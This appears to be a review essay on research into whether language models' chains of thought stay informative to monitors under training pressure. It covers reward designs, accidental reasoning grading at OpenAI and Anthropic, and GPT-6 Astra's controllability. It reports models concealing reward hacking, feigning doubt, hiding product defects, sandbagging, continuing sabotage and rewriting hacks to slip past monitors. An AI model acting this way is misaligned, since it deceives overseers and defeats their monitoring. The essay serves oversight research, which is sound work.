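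Xiong and colleagues checked for this problem with a second test. They changed the conclusion at the end of a chain of thought and looked at whether the final answer changed too. In the larger model, the results agreed well with g-mean². In the smaller one, they agreed on mathematics but less consistently on general questions. The gains in the larger model are therefore probably real, though the hint test may exaggerate them.

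These findings are compatible with those of Anwar and colleagues. In the free-gift experiments, the model earned the task reward only for correct answers, which written working helps it to find, whereas a flaw in the mathematics and Lean experiments let the model earn the reward without useful working. Xiong and colleagues didn't penalise models for mentioning hints in their answers, so their results can't show whether the free gift would persist under the kind of pressure that Hadida and colleagues put on summaries. Commercial training can combine correct-answer rewards, flawed rewards and pressure on how answers look, and these experiments don't show which effect would be strongest.

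### What a ban on scoring the reasoning would miss

The experiments with content penalties are a good reason to adopt a rule against scoring the chain of thought, at least with that kind of score. But the rule would have allowed nearly everything in the experiments on outcome rewards and summaries, including those in which the reasoning stopped revealing the cheating.

Developers can also break the rule without noticing, as Korbak and colleagues describe. If the people who rate a model's answers can also see its reasoning, they may prefer answers that come with reasoning they like. A reward model trained on their ratings will learn some of that preference, even if it later scores only answers.

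Reading the reasoning to improve the training tasks can have a similar effect over several training runs. Suppose a set of tasks has 20 flaws, and models mention 15 of them in their reasoning when they exploit them. Once the developer fixes those 15, the remaining five are the ones that models exploit without mentioning them, so any cheating that the next run reinforces will also go unmentioned. The developer should still fix the flaws it finds, but if models stop mentioning flaws, that doesn't prove none are left.

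Some kinds of training change a model's reasoning without using any reward. Yong and colleagues' fine-tuning on characters' voices lowered average g-mean² on hidden side tasks from 0.94 to 0.68. The training involved no monitor and no examples of concealment, and the tests included no instruction to hide anything.

A model can also learn to disguise its reasoning from documents about monitoring. Anwar and colleagues repeated an experiment by Haskins and colleagues (2026) with a customer-support model. They fine-tuned it first on documents that taught it to conceal product defects, then on documents that described a monitor and the threat of shutdown if its reasoning revealed the concealment. None of the documents contained an example of disguised reasoning. When a product had a defect, the original model denied it 0.7% of the time and the fine-tuned model 55.6% of the time. The monitor caught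 only 39.5% of the fine-tuned model's denials.

A ban on scoring the reasoning may therefore be necessary to keep it informative, but it is not enough. The ban may also be too broad, since rewarding sound steps improved mathematical reasoning, although those experiments did not test whether the reasoning would reveal cheating. A developer who adopts the ban still has to fix flaws in the outcome reward and test whether the reasoning remains informative. The developer also needs to be careful about penalising a model when its answers admit misconduct, because that penalty can remove the admission from the reasoning too.

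## Whether exploratory and uncertain thoughts disappear

Most experiments on scored reasoning test whether the text still reveals cheating. In 1993 Greenspan worried that people would stop trying out ideas they might later reject, and a model that never cheats could lose that habit too. Some rewards on reasoning text remove detours and expressions of doubt, while others have increased them.

### Alternatives, doubts and disclosure

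Comparing approaches, expressing doubt and disclosing what decides the answer each need their own measure, because a reward can change one without changing the others. On the list function, a model that writes "I could sort the list or keep a running maximum, and the second is faster" compares two approaches without expressing doubt. If it writes "Hmm, maybe this fails on negative numbers", it expresses doubt about a single approach. It could write either of these and still leave out "I'll return the two expected values", which discloses the cheat.

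Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026), in *CEDAR-GRPO*, used a second language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, to count the alternatives in a model's chain of thought. Gemini quoted every place where the model explored different explanations for the same facts, excluding rewordings of one explanation and alternatives that the model dropped at once. Gemini also counted backtracking, where the model identifies a mistake and changes course, and elimination, where the model rules out an alternative for a stated reason.

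The simplest measure of doubt is a word count. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, counted occurrences of ten words, including "wait", "perhaps" and "might". This method misses doubts that the model expresses in other words. The list also includes "alternatively", which may only introduce another approach.

Disclosure is the hardest of the three to measure, because researchers have to know what drove the answer. In the hint tests behind g-mean², they solve this by planting the influence themselves. A judge can also rate *coverage*, how fully the text sets out the reasoning needed to reach the output, but a judge who doesn't know about an influence can't tell when the text leaves it out.

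### What a length penalty removes

Length penalties are the clearest example of a process reward that discourages detours. An abandoned approach can take as many words as a successful one, and the penalty is the same for both.

In their follow-up study, Anwar and colleagues applied such a penalty to GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, while training it on science questions. The model wrote eight responses to each question. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0, except that when all eight answers were correct, a response of length $\ell$ earned

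$$R = 1 - \max\left(0,\ \frac{\ell - m}{L - m}\right)$$

Here $m$ is the median length of the eight responses and $L$ is the length of the longest. A response no longer than the median loses no points. If the median is 400 tokens and the longest response is 1,000, a 700-token response loses half a point and the longest loses one point.

The penalty applies only when all eight answers are correct. This is meant to protect hard questions, where the model sometimes fails and may need exploratory steps. The table shows results on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and on the AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. A judge rated each chain of thought from 0 to 4 on both coverage and legibility, and the monitorability score is the square root of their product.

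| | Before | After 100 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA: median reasoning tokens | 881 | 367 | 261 |
| GPQA: judged monitorability | 3.794 | 3.617 | 3.480 |
| GPQA: monitorability, worst of four attempts | 3.639 | 3.335 | 3.141 |
| GPQA: coverage | 3.670 | 3.394 | 3.235 |
| GPQA: accuracy | 50.4% | 46.5% | 44.3% |
| AIME: accuracy | 77.9% | 60.8% | 58.8% |

Monitorability fell mostly because steps were missing. Coverage fell by 0.44, and the other figures imply that legibility fell by at most 0.26. The accuracy figures suggest that this requirement did little to protect hard problems. The model had not trained on AIME problems, but its reasoning on them also became much shorter, and it solved far fewer of them.

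The monitorability score probably understates the loss of exploration. It fell by only 8%, while length fell by 70%. A chain of thought that omits rejected approaches can still contain every step that led to the answer, and so receive the full 4 points.

Anwar and colleagues found no sign that the sentences left after the penalty mattered more to the answer, on average, as they should have if the penalty had removed only padding. They cut each chain of thought after every eighth sentence and had the model finish it 32 times from each cut. They then looked for eight-sentence stretches that changed the probability of the model's own final answer by more than 10 percentage points. Before the penalty, 29.0% of stretches had this effect. After 200 steps, 26.4% did, although the average chain of thought had shrunk from 71 sentences to 24. The difference between the two percentages is within the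 margin of error.

The model with shortened reasoning was also better at shaping that reasoning on instruction. It followed restrictions on its chain of thought 9.1% of the time, compared with 3.2% before. Shorter reasoning leaves fewer chances to break a rule, but after adjusting for that, the rate was 6.1%, still nearly double the original. Further training with a different reward recovered part of the lost monitorability.

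### Paying for falling uncertainty

A length penalty doesn't take content into account. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ETR*, designed a reward that depends on the model's uncertainty instead. They measured uncertainty as entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probabilities over many possible next tokens and zero when it is certain of the next one. In their samples, entropy was often high where the model was reconsidering, using words such as "but" and "wait". Rewarding low entropy everywhere could therefore remove reconsideration altogether. They also found that chains of thought were much shorter when entropy tended to fall from step to step.

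Their Entropy Trend Reward pays for that fall. The method splits the reasoning into steps at blank lines and measures the entropy $H_t$ after each step. It then keeps a running total that gives most weight to recent changes:

$$S_t = \gamma S_{t-1} + (H_{t-1} - H_t), \qquad R_{\text{entropy}} = \sum_{t=2}^{T} S_t$$

The total starts at zero, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. A wrong answer gets a reward of −1 and a correct one gets $1 + \lambda R_{\text{entropy}}$, where $\lambda$ is the weight of the entropy reward.

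Rewarding the total fall in entropy would not distinguish a direct chain from a wandering one, because only the first and last values would count. The running total rewards early drops more than late ones, because a drop carries over into every later step. The following chains, with invented values, all start at 1.0 and end at 0.2.

| Chain of thought | Entropy after each of five steps | $R_{\text{entropy}}$ |
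|---|---|---|
| Settles on an approach early | 1.0, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Raises a doubt and resolves it | 1.0, 0.4, 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 | 1.9 |
| Keeps its options open until the end | 1.0, 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 | 1.1 |

The model can still express doubt, but doing so lowers its reward even when its answer is right. The reward shortened a 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning by 67% across four benchmarks and raised accuracy by 9.9%, so discouraging detours doesn't always make a model worse at its task. Xiong, Liu and colleagues judged the results by accuracy and length, so it's unclear how many alternatives or doubts the model stopped writing down.

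The method relies on the outcome reward to penalise hasty mistakes. If a task's test is flawed, an exploit counts as correct, and the entropy reward would then favour a model that uses the exploit immediately over one that hesitates first. The hesitation would probably make the exploit easier for a monitor to catch.

### A grader that knows the answer

Doubt can also disappear because the grader already has the correct solution, and so has no reason to be uncertain. In self-distillation, one copy of a model, the teacher, sees the solution, while another copy, the student, attempts the problem without it. Training moves the student's probability for each next token towards the teacher's, so it scores each token of the reasoning.

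Kim and colleagues first measured how much the solution changes the teacher's style. They gave a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model 100 mathematics problems that it usually got wrong. Without the solution, it wrote about 13,000 tokens and used the ten marker words 183 times per problem. With the full solution, it wrote about 1,900 tokens and used them 9 times. The count fell partly because the text was shorter, but the rate also fell, from 14 per thousand tokens to fewer than 5.

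They then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct solutions, either ones it had written unaided or the confident ones. The model scored 55% on the 2024 AIME before this training, 51% after training on its own unaided solutions, and 20% after training on the confident ones. But the confident solutions were also about a sixth as long, so the comparison doesn't show whether the score fell because they expressed less doubt or because they included less working.

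When the teacher scored the student's own attempts, the student did about 40% worse on the 2024 AIME and used far fewer marker words. Ordinary training on outcome rewards slightly increased both the AIME score and the use of marker words. The damage was smaller when the teacher saw only the written-up solution, without the reasoning behind it.

The effect depends on the model and the subject. Another model, Qwen3-8B, used fewer marker words after ordinary outcome training and did about as well as before, so some of its doubts were evidently unnecessary. In chemistry, self-distillation made responses shorter and better. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the range of problems, since a model can safely be confident when the test closely resembles its training. *Teach Yourself Where to Look* (2026) reports a form of self-distillation in which markers of doubt became more frequent during training.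 Wrong answers contained more of them than right ones, so an increase isn't necessarily an improvement.

### Rewards that widen the search

Salimi and colleagues worked on finding the best explanation for incomplete evidence, a problem where alternatives matter. In one of their examples, a man gazes into a fountain and walks away whistling, and the model has to decide whether he made a wish on a shooting star or with a penny. A model trained only on correct answers decided he had seen the star reflected in the water.

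Salimi and colleagues gave equal weight to three scores. The first was for a correct answer, and the second was the share of details in the evidence that the reasoning connected to its explanation. The third depended on whether the model reasoned from the evidence towards an explanation or assumed an explanation and worked back. The table gives the average number of instances per chain of thought for one 7-billion-parameter model, on ten sets of problems that it hadn't trained on.

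| Counted in the reasoning | Before training | Correct answers only | All three rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring distinct explanations | 1.22 | 1.16 | 1.53 |
| Ruling out an alternative with a reason | 0.79 | 0.97 | 1.29 |
| Backtracking | 0.69 | 0.93 | 1.09 |
| Expressions of uncertainty | 0.87 | 0.92 | 1.37 |

None of these counts was part of the reward. The increase in exploration may have come from the second score, since a model that has to account for every detail will come across some that don't fit its first idea. All four models in the study were also more accurate than with training on correct answers alone, by an average of 2.7 percentage points.

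The fall from 1.22 to 1.16 is small and comes from a single model, so it is weak evidence that outcome rewards narrow the search. Under the same reward, backtracking rose by a third. The counts are per chain of thought, so they would rise if the model wrote more. Programs checked the answers, but one language model graded the reasoning during training and a different one graded it for these counts.

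In *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model rewarded only for correctness and format used more and more words such as "verify" and "check" as training went on. These words increased both in the reasoning before the correct answer first appeared and in the reasoning after it. The earlier checks may have helped the model find the answer, but many of the later ones were probably unnecessary.

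A process reward can try to distinguish useful reflections from useless ones. *R2-Write* (2026) trained models for open-ended writing with a reward for the quality of their reflections and revisions. A judge then assessed whether each reflection identified a real problem and whether the final text included the proposed change. These ratings improved substantially, and the reasoning became 20% shorter than with ordinary reinforcement learning, so the reward evidently encouraged useful reflections without increasing their number.

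### How much of the text is needed

A reward that removes half of a model's detours matters less if the model didn't need them. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the reasoning was needed in 1,880 correct solutions to school and competition mathematics problems by four models, including DeepSeek-R1. They kept only the first step of the reasoning, forced the model to answer, and then added one step at a time until the answer was right. They counted everything after that point as redundant.

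Between 61% and 93% of the steps were redundant, depending on the model and the problem set. In six of the eight combinations, the first step alone was enough for at least half of the solutions. An outside model, GPT-4o mini, needed more of the text to reach the right answer, so 31% to 60% of the steps were redundant for it. Harder problems required more of the reasoning, but even on the hardest ones the four models could do without 46% to 85% of their steps.

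Zhai and colleagues blame rewards that ignore length. They prove, in a mathematical model of the process, that stopping at any finite length is never optimal under such a reward, and they recommend a length penalty. The results from GPT-OSS-120B show that a length penalty can remove steps that a model needs.

The redundancy figures also depend on the problems. If a model can solve a problem without written reasoning, a high figure may reflect that ability more than wasted thought. A step the model doesn't need may also still be informative to a monitor. For example, a model could write cheating code without first writing "I'll just return the two expected values", but that sentence could help a monitor detect the cheating.

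Doubts can likewise be useful on average even if most of them lead nowhere. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, examined cases in which reasoning models questioned an earlier step without having found an error. The earlier reasoning was wrong in only about a quarter of these cases.

The same study cut off failed solutions from two models that seldom expressed self-doubt and inserted a short phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?" About 15% of the attempts then reached the right answer, even though the phrase gave no clue to the mistake. Some attempts also succeeded when the model continued from the same place without the phrase, but almost none did when it had written 90% of its solution.

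Kim and colleagues explain this by arguing that a doubt can't affect later text until the model writes it down. That is probably too strong, since later tokens can use some of the internal results from earlier ones. But a written doubt re-enters the model at the bottom layer, so the model can do far more computation on it. A reward that removes written doubts may therefore remove some of the model's checking too, and a developer who looked only at successful solutions would see those doubts as mostly wasted words.

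### When narrower reasoning is easier to monitor

Less exploration can make a model's reasoning easier to monitor. In the free-gift experiments, Xiong and colleagues compared models at different points in training and found that those with lower entropy usually had higher g-mean². The correlation was −0.82 for the smaller model on medical questions. They suggest that training on correct answers narrows the model to a smaller set of reasoning patterns, which are easier to follow. However, other things were also changing over the course of training.

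A model's output can have low entropy without containing fewer ideas. If a model always lists the same three approaches in the same order, each word is predictable, but the model still considers three approaches. The entropy figures alone therefore can't show whether the gain came with a loss of alternatives within each chain of thought.

The g-mean² score can rise even as a model's written reasoning becomes less useful to the developer. A monitor may wrongly flag an honest model that considers a cheat and rejects it. If training removes such thoughts from the text, the monitor makes fewer false alarms and g-mean² goes up. With 90% of real cases caught, a fall in false alarms from 5% to 1% would raise it from 0.855 to 0.891. But the developer would lose useful information, because a rejected cheat points to a flaw in the task before any model has exploited it.

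Xiong and colleagues found that monitorability fell as logic puzzles became larger, and that it was lower on hard science questions than on easier ones. A model has the most reason to consider alternatives and express doubts when a question is hard, so results from easy tests may be a poor guide to whether a monitor can follow that kind of reasoning.

### Doubt as a disguise

Expressions of doubt that remain in a model's reasoning may not be sincere. In Hadida and colleagues' experiments on unfamiliar tasks, some models under a penalty feigned uncertainty in their reasoning and then chose the improper answer that the extra information favoured. They did so almost every time on the training tasks, which makes real indecision unlikely. A monitor looking for signs of intent would find apparent confusion instead.

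This can happen without the model planning a deception, since hesitant text avoided the penalty. Salimi and colleagues anticipated this kind of problem and left uncertainty and backtracking out of their rewards, because a model could easily earn points by hedging and by making up mistakes to correct.

Researchers can check expressed doubt against behaviour. If a model says it can't decide between two answers but picks the same one in all 50 runs, the doubt doesn't describe how it chooses. They can also remove the doubtful sentence, let the model continue, and see whether the answer changes. Neither test is conclusive for a single chain of thought, since a model can have a real doubt and resolve it the same way each time.

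### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have counted doubts, alternatives or abandoned ideas before and after a penalty for misconduct in the reasoning. Kim and colleagues came close in one of their self-distillation experiments, where they penalised the ten marker words directly during ordinary reinforcement learning. But they did this to explain losses in mathematical performance, and their penalty targeted doubt itself, whereas a misconduct penalty would affect doubt only indirectly.

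The other results don't settle what a misconduct penalty would do. Length penalties and teachers that know the answer can suppress exploration because they favour short or confident text, which a misconduct penalty needn't do. The penalised models in Anwar and colleagues' coding task wrote the longest chains of thought in that study, so any loss of exploration might not make the text shorter. The thoughts most at risk are probably those that resemble misconduct, such as an exploit the model considers and rejects, or a doubt about whether the user would approve.

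Much of the material for a study already exists. Anwar and colleagues and Hadida and colleagues have trained models under misconduct penalties, and copies trained without a penalty exist for the coding task. A judge with instructions like those of Salimi and colleagues could read the reasoning from both and count rejected exploits separately from other rejected ideas. If only the count of rejected exploits were lower in the penalized models, that would mean the penalty had hidden warnings about the task. If both counts were lower, that would suggest the penalty had more generally narrowed what the model writes down.

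## What is known about released models

The experiments so far compared copies of a model trained with and without a score on its reasoning. Outsiders have no such pair for any leading commercial model. They do have measurements showing that some recent models are harder to monitor, and developers' reports of accidentally showing graders reasoning that was meant to go unscored. These accidents probably explain little of why these models are harder to monitor, but scoring may have contributed in less direct ways.

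### The grading OpenAI did not intend

Since its first reasoning models, OpenAI has tried to reward results without scoring the reasoning. In *An Alien Mind*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that the company hid o1-preview's chain of thought mainly to protect it from supervision. A secondary reason, which Willison had suspected, was to keep rivals from training on the text.

In 2026, OpenAI built a tool to detect breaches of this rule and ran it over past training. OpenAI found that its language-model graders had received the chain of thought in part of the training of some recent models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant.

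OpenAI showed a draft of its findings to Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, and revised it in response to criticism. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* puts the share for GPT-5.4 Thinking at 1.5% of attempts. It is unclear whether that figure covers all of the model's reinforcement learning or only one part of it.

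OpenAI checked whether graders gave different scores when they could see the reasoning, and found no effect that it could easily measure. It also tracked a monitorability score through the affected stages of training, and the score stayed fairly constant. For GPT-5.4 Instant, it also repeated the training and again found no effect on the score. It did not repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI concluded that the grading was unlikely to have had substantial effects.

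Redwood Research mostly agreed. Its reviewer estimated that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the news would otherwise have caused. Much of the remaining concern is that the check on the graders is imprecise. Two graders that can't see the reasoning may still give different verdicts, perhaps in 3% of cases, if their instructions differ slightly. With that much variation, nobody would notice if seeing the reasoning changed the verdict in another 1%.

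A change that small could still matter in a very long training run. The review assumes that the pressure adds up in proportion to its size:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = N \times \frac{\sigma_{\text{CoT}}}{\sigma_R}$$

Here $N$ is the number of attempts scored by the affected grader, $\sigma_R$ is the spread of rewards, and $\sigma_{\text{CoT}}$ is the spread that comes from the grader seeing the reasoning. $N_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of attempts scored purely on their reasoning that would have the same effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, a run had 10 million attempts. The grader would have scored 150,000 of them, and if $\sigma_{\text{CoT}}$ were 1% of $\sigma_R$, the effect would be the same as scoring 1,500 attempts on reasoning alone.

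The true size of the run is a commercial secret. Redwood Research suggests it might have involved ten trillion tokens, of which up to 1.5 billion could have been subject to the pressure. Redwood thinks it plausible that even this small fraction is more reinforcement learning than in almost any study of how quickly monitorability declines.

The monitorability score might also fail to detect the damage. In one scenario from the review, a model mentions power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marks down only those, or about 15 attempts in every million. (The review's figure is ten times higher, apparently because of a multiplication error.) The model could learn to stop mentioning such goals without any change in its score on the standard tests. The reviewer estimated a roughly 3% chance that the grading had suppressed something of this kind. A monitor would probably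 still catch such a model taking a harmful action, so the main loss would be early evidence of what the model was inclined to do.

OpenAI also ran experiments that put pressure on reasoning, and nearly all of them had more affected samples than any released model did. The pressure did not change the properties OpenAI examined, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. This is reassuring evidence that small amounts of pressure do not stop a model from expressing doubt in its reasoning. But rare admissions may disappear at a different rate from a hesitant tone, and Redwood Research asked for experiments that test for such admissions.

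How convincing this is depends on how much the reader trusts OpenAI. The reviewer found the case very reasonable if the company's unexplained statements were sound, but "absolutely not convincing" if it had chosen its evidence selectively.

### Exposed reasoning at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports a larger accident in the training of Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company released to a small group of customers in April. A technical error gave the reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes (attempts at a task). The affected tasks were operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of STEM problems. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

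The 8% is an upper limit on the share of episodes in which this error let the reasoning affect the reward, because code that can see the reasoning doesn't necessarily use it. For example, a program that compares the last number in a response with an answer key would give the same reward with or without the reasoning. But in some cases the reasoning reached preference models, whose scores it could easily affect.

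Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* sets this error beside two earlier ones.

| Models | How the reasoning became visible | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Unclear priorities about avoiding it | No figure given |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | An earlier technical error | Under 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training |
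| Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview | A later technical error | About 8% of episodes for Mythos Preview |

Redwood Research argues that Anthropic should have changed its process after the earlier Opus 4.6 error, and that the later error was easy to find. If 8% of episodes were affected, someone who read 100 random inputs to the reward code, looking for reasoning that shouldn't be there, would have had a 99.98% chance of seeing at least one case. The same check would have had at most a 1% chance of catching the earlier error. Redwood Research also acknowledges that Anthropic's safety case did not rely much on readable reasoning, so keeping it readable was not a top priority. The same post, written before OpenAI disclosed its own accident, applauded OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" in keeping its models' reasoning free of such pressure.

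Anthropic says it does not know whether the error significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning, and its test results are mixed. On SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing, Mythos Preview succeeded in 3.8% of runs with long chains of thought, compared with about 0% for earlier models. That might reflect better control over what the reasoning contains. But Mythos Preview was worse than Opus 4.6 at keeping a secret password through a long conversation. It also solved mathematics problems just as well when Anthropic replaced its reasoning with a paraphrase, so it was not relying on a hidden code in the wording.

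A comparison of the three affected models gives some evidence that the error was not the main influence. *Excerpts and Notes on Mythos Model Card* describes a test in which each model took over work that already contained small acts of research sabotage. The later of two versions of Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6 and 4% for Sonnet 4.6. When Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its output was much more likely to conflict with its reasoning. All three models were trained with the same error, so exposure alone can't explain the difference unless it affected Mythos Preview more heavily.

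Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic's tools for examining a model's internal computation indicated that, in about 29% of transcripts, Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested but didn't write this in its reasoning. A penalty could cause that omission, but the model might also have had no reason to write the suspicion down, since noticing that a situation looks artificial probably takes no written steps.

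Older rewards may have had a more lasting influence than the recent accidents. Early in its training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts written by earlier Claude models, which had learned from still earlier ones. Anthropic says in a footnote that this line goes back to models with "some incentives to minimize harmful content" in their reasoning. A content reward that Anthropic stopped using long ago could therefore still influence how its models write.

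Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks that Anthropic's models put less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's do, largely because of pressure from training. He doesn't consider the accidents the main cause. In his view, Claude does not distinguish strongly between its reasoning and its answer, and sometimes reasons in the answer, so rewards on answers change the reasoning too. Experiments on small models demonstrated this spillover. He expects it mainly to affect how readily the model writes its thoughts down, and to do less to improve its ability to reason without words.

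Anthropic also measured how much a monitor's feedback helps a model conceal reward hacking. It took transcripts of reward hacking that its training monitor reliably caught and had Mythos Preview rewrite them to look less suspicious. After a single rewrite, the monitor still caught every kind of hack often enough to rate it a severe issue. With up to 50 attempts per transcript and access to the monitor's reasoning, the model brought about 40% of the hacks below that threshold. Anthropic does not train against this monitor, but a developer that did would give its model feedback on far more attempts.

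### From almost no control to a great deal

A model can hide its reasoning on purpose only if it can control what it writes in its chain of thought (CoT). In March 2026, OpenAI published a study that found models had very little of this control, called CoT controllability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed instructions about its reasoning 2.7% of the time, compared with 61.9% for instructions about its final output. Larger models had more control, and all models had less when they reasoned for longer.

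The test, called CoT-Control, contains more than 13,000 tasks. Each pairs an ordinary benchmark problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as avoiding certain keywords or writing only in lowercase. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) gives results for GPT-6 Astra and two predecessors on the question-answering part of the test. It also includes measurements AISI made with its own tests.

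| | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the instruction (OpenAI, reasoning of 750–1,250 tokens) | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Followed the instruction (AISI) | – | 48% | 93% |
| Mathematics with no written reasoning (AISI) | – | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

The two sets of controllability figures differ greatly for the same model, so they are useful only for comparing models within a row. The times in the last row indicate the difficulty of problems that each model solved in half of its attempts. 凤凰网科技's report on AISI's tests gave somewhat higher times.

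Some of Astra's responses show this control. OpenAI asked who was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told the models to think about anything else in their reasoning. GPT-5.5 and Sol wrote about the instruction and then about the question. Astra described sunlight crossing a wooden desk and a mug near a window, then answered correctly. It could leave the subject out altogether because recalling a name takes no written steps. In another case, Astra had to alternate capital and lowercase letters while working on a physics problem. It did so, but it still wrote out the calculation, so only the appearance of the working changed.

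Claude's history on this measure is harder to interpret. In *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Claude models previously had much more control than OpenAI's, and that Anthropic's accidental training might be the reason. Sonnet 4.5's score of 2.7% suggests that any large lead came with later models, which is also when the 8% error occurred. But those models were also more capable, and larger models had more control in the March study. By one measure, Mythos Preview had more control than the later Mythos 5.1, so control doesn't rise with every release.

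The ability to control reasoning matters less if a model doesn't use it unprompted, and OpenAI's tests of this gave mixed results. In one, researchers told Astra to attack a decoy system, and a monitor that read only its reasoning caught every successful attack. When Astra was told that such a monitor was present, but not asked to hide anything, it wrote much less reasoning and the monitor caught substantially fewer successful attacks. Some of the successful attacks contained no reasoning. A monitor that could also see the model's actions still caught every successful attack.

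In another test, researchers told Astra to deliberately do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge. Mentioning the monitor made little difference. But when they explicitly told Astra to avoid detection, the monitor caught under 11% of its deliberate errors, compared with nearly 100% of Sol's. A deliberate wrong answer looks like an honest mistake, so it leaves little other evidence. Part of OpenAI's regular monitoring system, which reads actions as well as reasoning, caught almost none of these errors from either model.

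### Why GPT-6 Astra became harder to monitor

Opinion about monitoring was fairly calm in the spring. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* introduces a May report for which AISI interviewed 25 experts. Jordan Taylor, an AISI researcher, gave the personal view that oversight was "not great, not terrible" and that AI systems which deliberately misbehaved could usually be caught. When Astra came out in September, OpenAI itself reported that monitorability had decreased substantially, and AISI later found a wider decline in its work on trends.

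Astra was harder to monitor than Sol even when nobody asked it to hide anything. Its g-mean² on a standard set of tests was lower at most lengths of reasoning. OpenAI attributes most of the gap to Astra's shorter chains of thought, some of them empty, which left out evidence the monitor needed. On several tests, the gap largely closed when researchers compared longer chains of thought of similar length. But Astra's actions and final answers revealed more than Sol's, although in one test this was only because Astra hid stolen figures more clumsily.

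On some tasks, the length of the reasoning only partly explained the results. In one set of health questions, the patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but even Astra's longer reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. On coding tasks that a model could pass only by breaking a rule, Astra tended to describe its workaround as ordinary code cleanup, while Sol more openly described its own as a way around the rule. OpenAI considers this consistent with more motivated reasoning, but not necessarily with deliberate concealment.

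OpenAI's preferred explanation is that Astra can do more without writing out its reasoning. Tomek Korbak, a researcher there, reported that this no-CoT capability and controllability had risen together over several generations of models. A model with more no-CoT capability can clearly get by with shorter reasoning. The link with controllability is less direct, but a model that doesn't need its reasoning text to solve the problem can fill it with whatever it is told to write. A correlation over a few generations can't show whether one ability drives the other or some change in training drives both.

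Architecture is the most disputed cause. Just before the system card appeared, The Information reported that Astra used recurrent depth, also called a looped Transformer. A looped Transformer can send each token through its layers several times before it writes anything, while an ordinary one does so only once. The extra passes weaken the limit that makes written reasoning necessary for long tasks.

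After reading the news report, Greenblatt said this might be the worst single development for AI safety so far. He also said in Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition mathematics "entirely in its head". Pachocki replied that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current leading models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability" set off by confused reporting. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) notes that both men had worked on the 2025 position paper by Korbak and colleagues, which asked developers to measure and report monitorability.

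Pachocki's figure rules out the most alarming possibility, that Astra thinks at length without writing anything. It is less conclusive about the change from Sol to Astra, because if both models are within a factor of two of GPT-4, Astra could in principle be up to four times as deep as Sol. OpenAI says it is quite confident that architecture did not cause the rise in controllability, but outsiders can't check the design. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were worried less about Astra itself than about other companies adopting the technique and taking it much further.

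Mowshowitz doubts that greater ability explains everything. Given Astra's general capabilities, he would have expected it to manage problems of five to nine minutes without written reasoning, well short of 30.9 minutes. He also notes that the March study found less control after more reinforcement learning, whereas Astra's control grew during reinforcement learning. He sees the largest losses on tests where the reasoning could be used as evidence against the model. He suggests several other possible causes, including accidental pressure on the reasoning and exposure to training data that describes how AI companies monitor their models.

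His expected range is a judgement, not a forecast from a tested formula. AISI also warns that Astra may have seen some of the mathematics problems before, which would inflate its result. The reversal during reinforcement learning is stronger evidence that something about the training changed. OpenAI confirms the reversal and says it is still investigating the causes.

OpenAI is somewhat reassured by its results on tasks that require written reasoning. It asked Astra to secretly solve a hard mathematics problem while writing software, choosing problems that took the model between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. Astra could solve them, but a monitor with access to both its reasoning and its actions always detected the secret work. OpenAI infers that the danger is probably limited to misconduct that a model can carry out without a chain of thought.

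That inference is too generous, because the monitor was looking specifically for irrelevant mathematics, and every step of such a problem is easy to recognise as mathematics. Mowshowitz compares the general case to a revolutionary whose notebook the secret police will read. He can still use it for train timetables, as long as he never mentions the revolution in it. Bürger and colleagues' thyroid experiment showed much the same.

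### How much scoring can explain

OpenAI says it is "fairly confident" that Astra's reasoning was under no significant direct grading pressure. If so, the sharpest decline reported so far occurred in a model trained without much direct grading of its reasoning. The known accidents also involved small shares of training, and the one repeated training run, for GPT-5.4 Instant, showed no effect on the monitorability score. That run is the closest thing to a matched comparison for a released model, but it tested only a small amount of grading on one model, and the other copy is not public.

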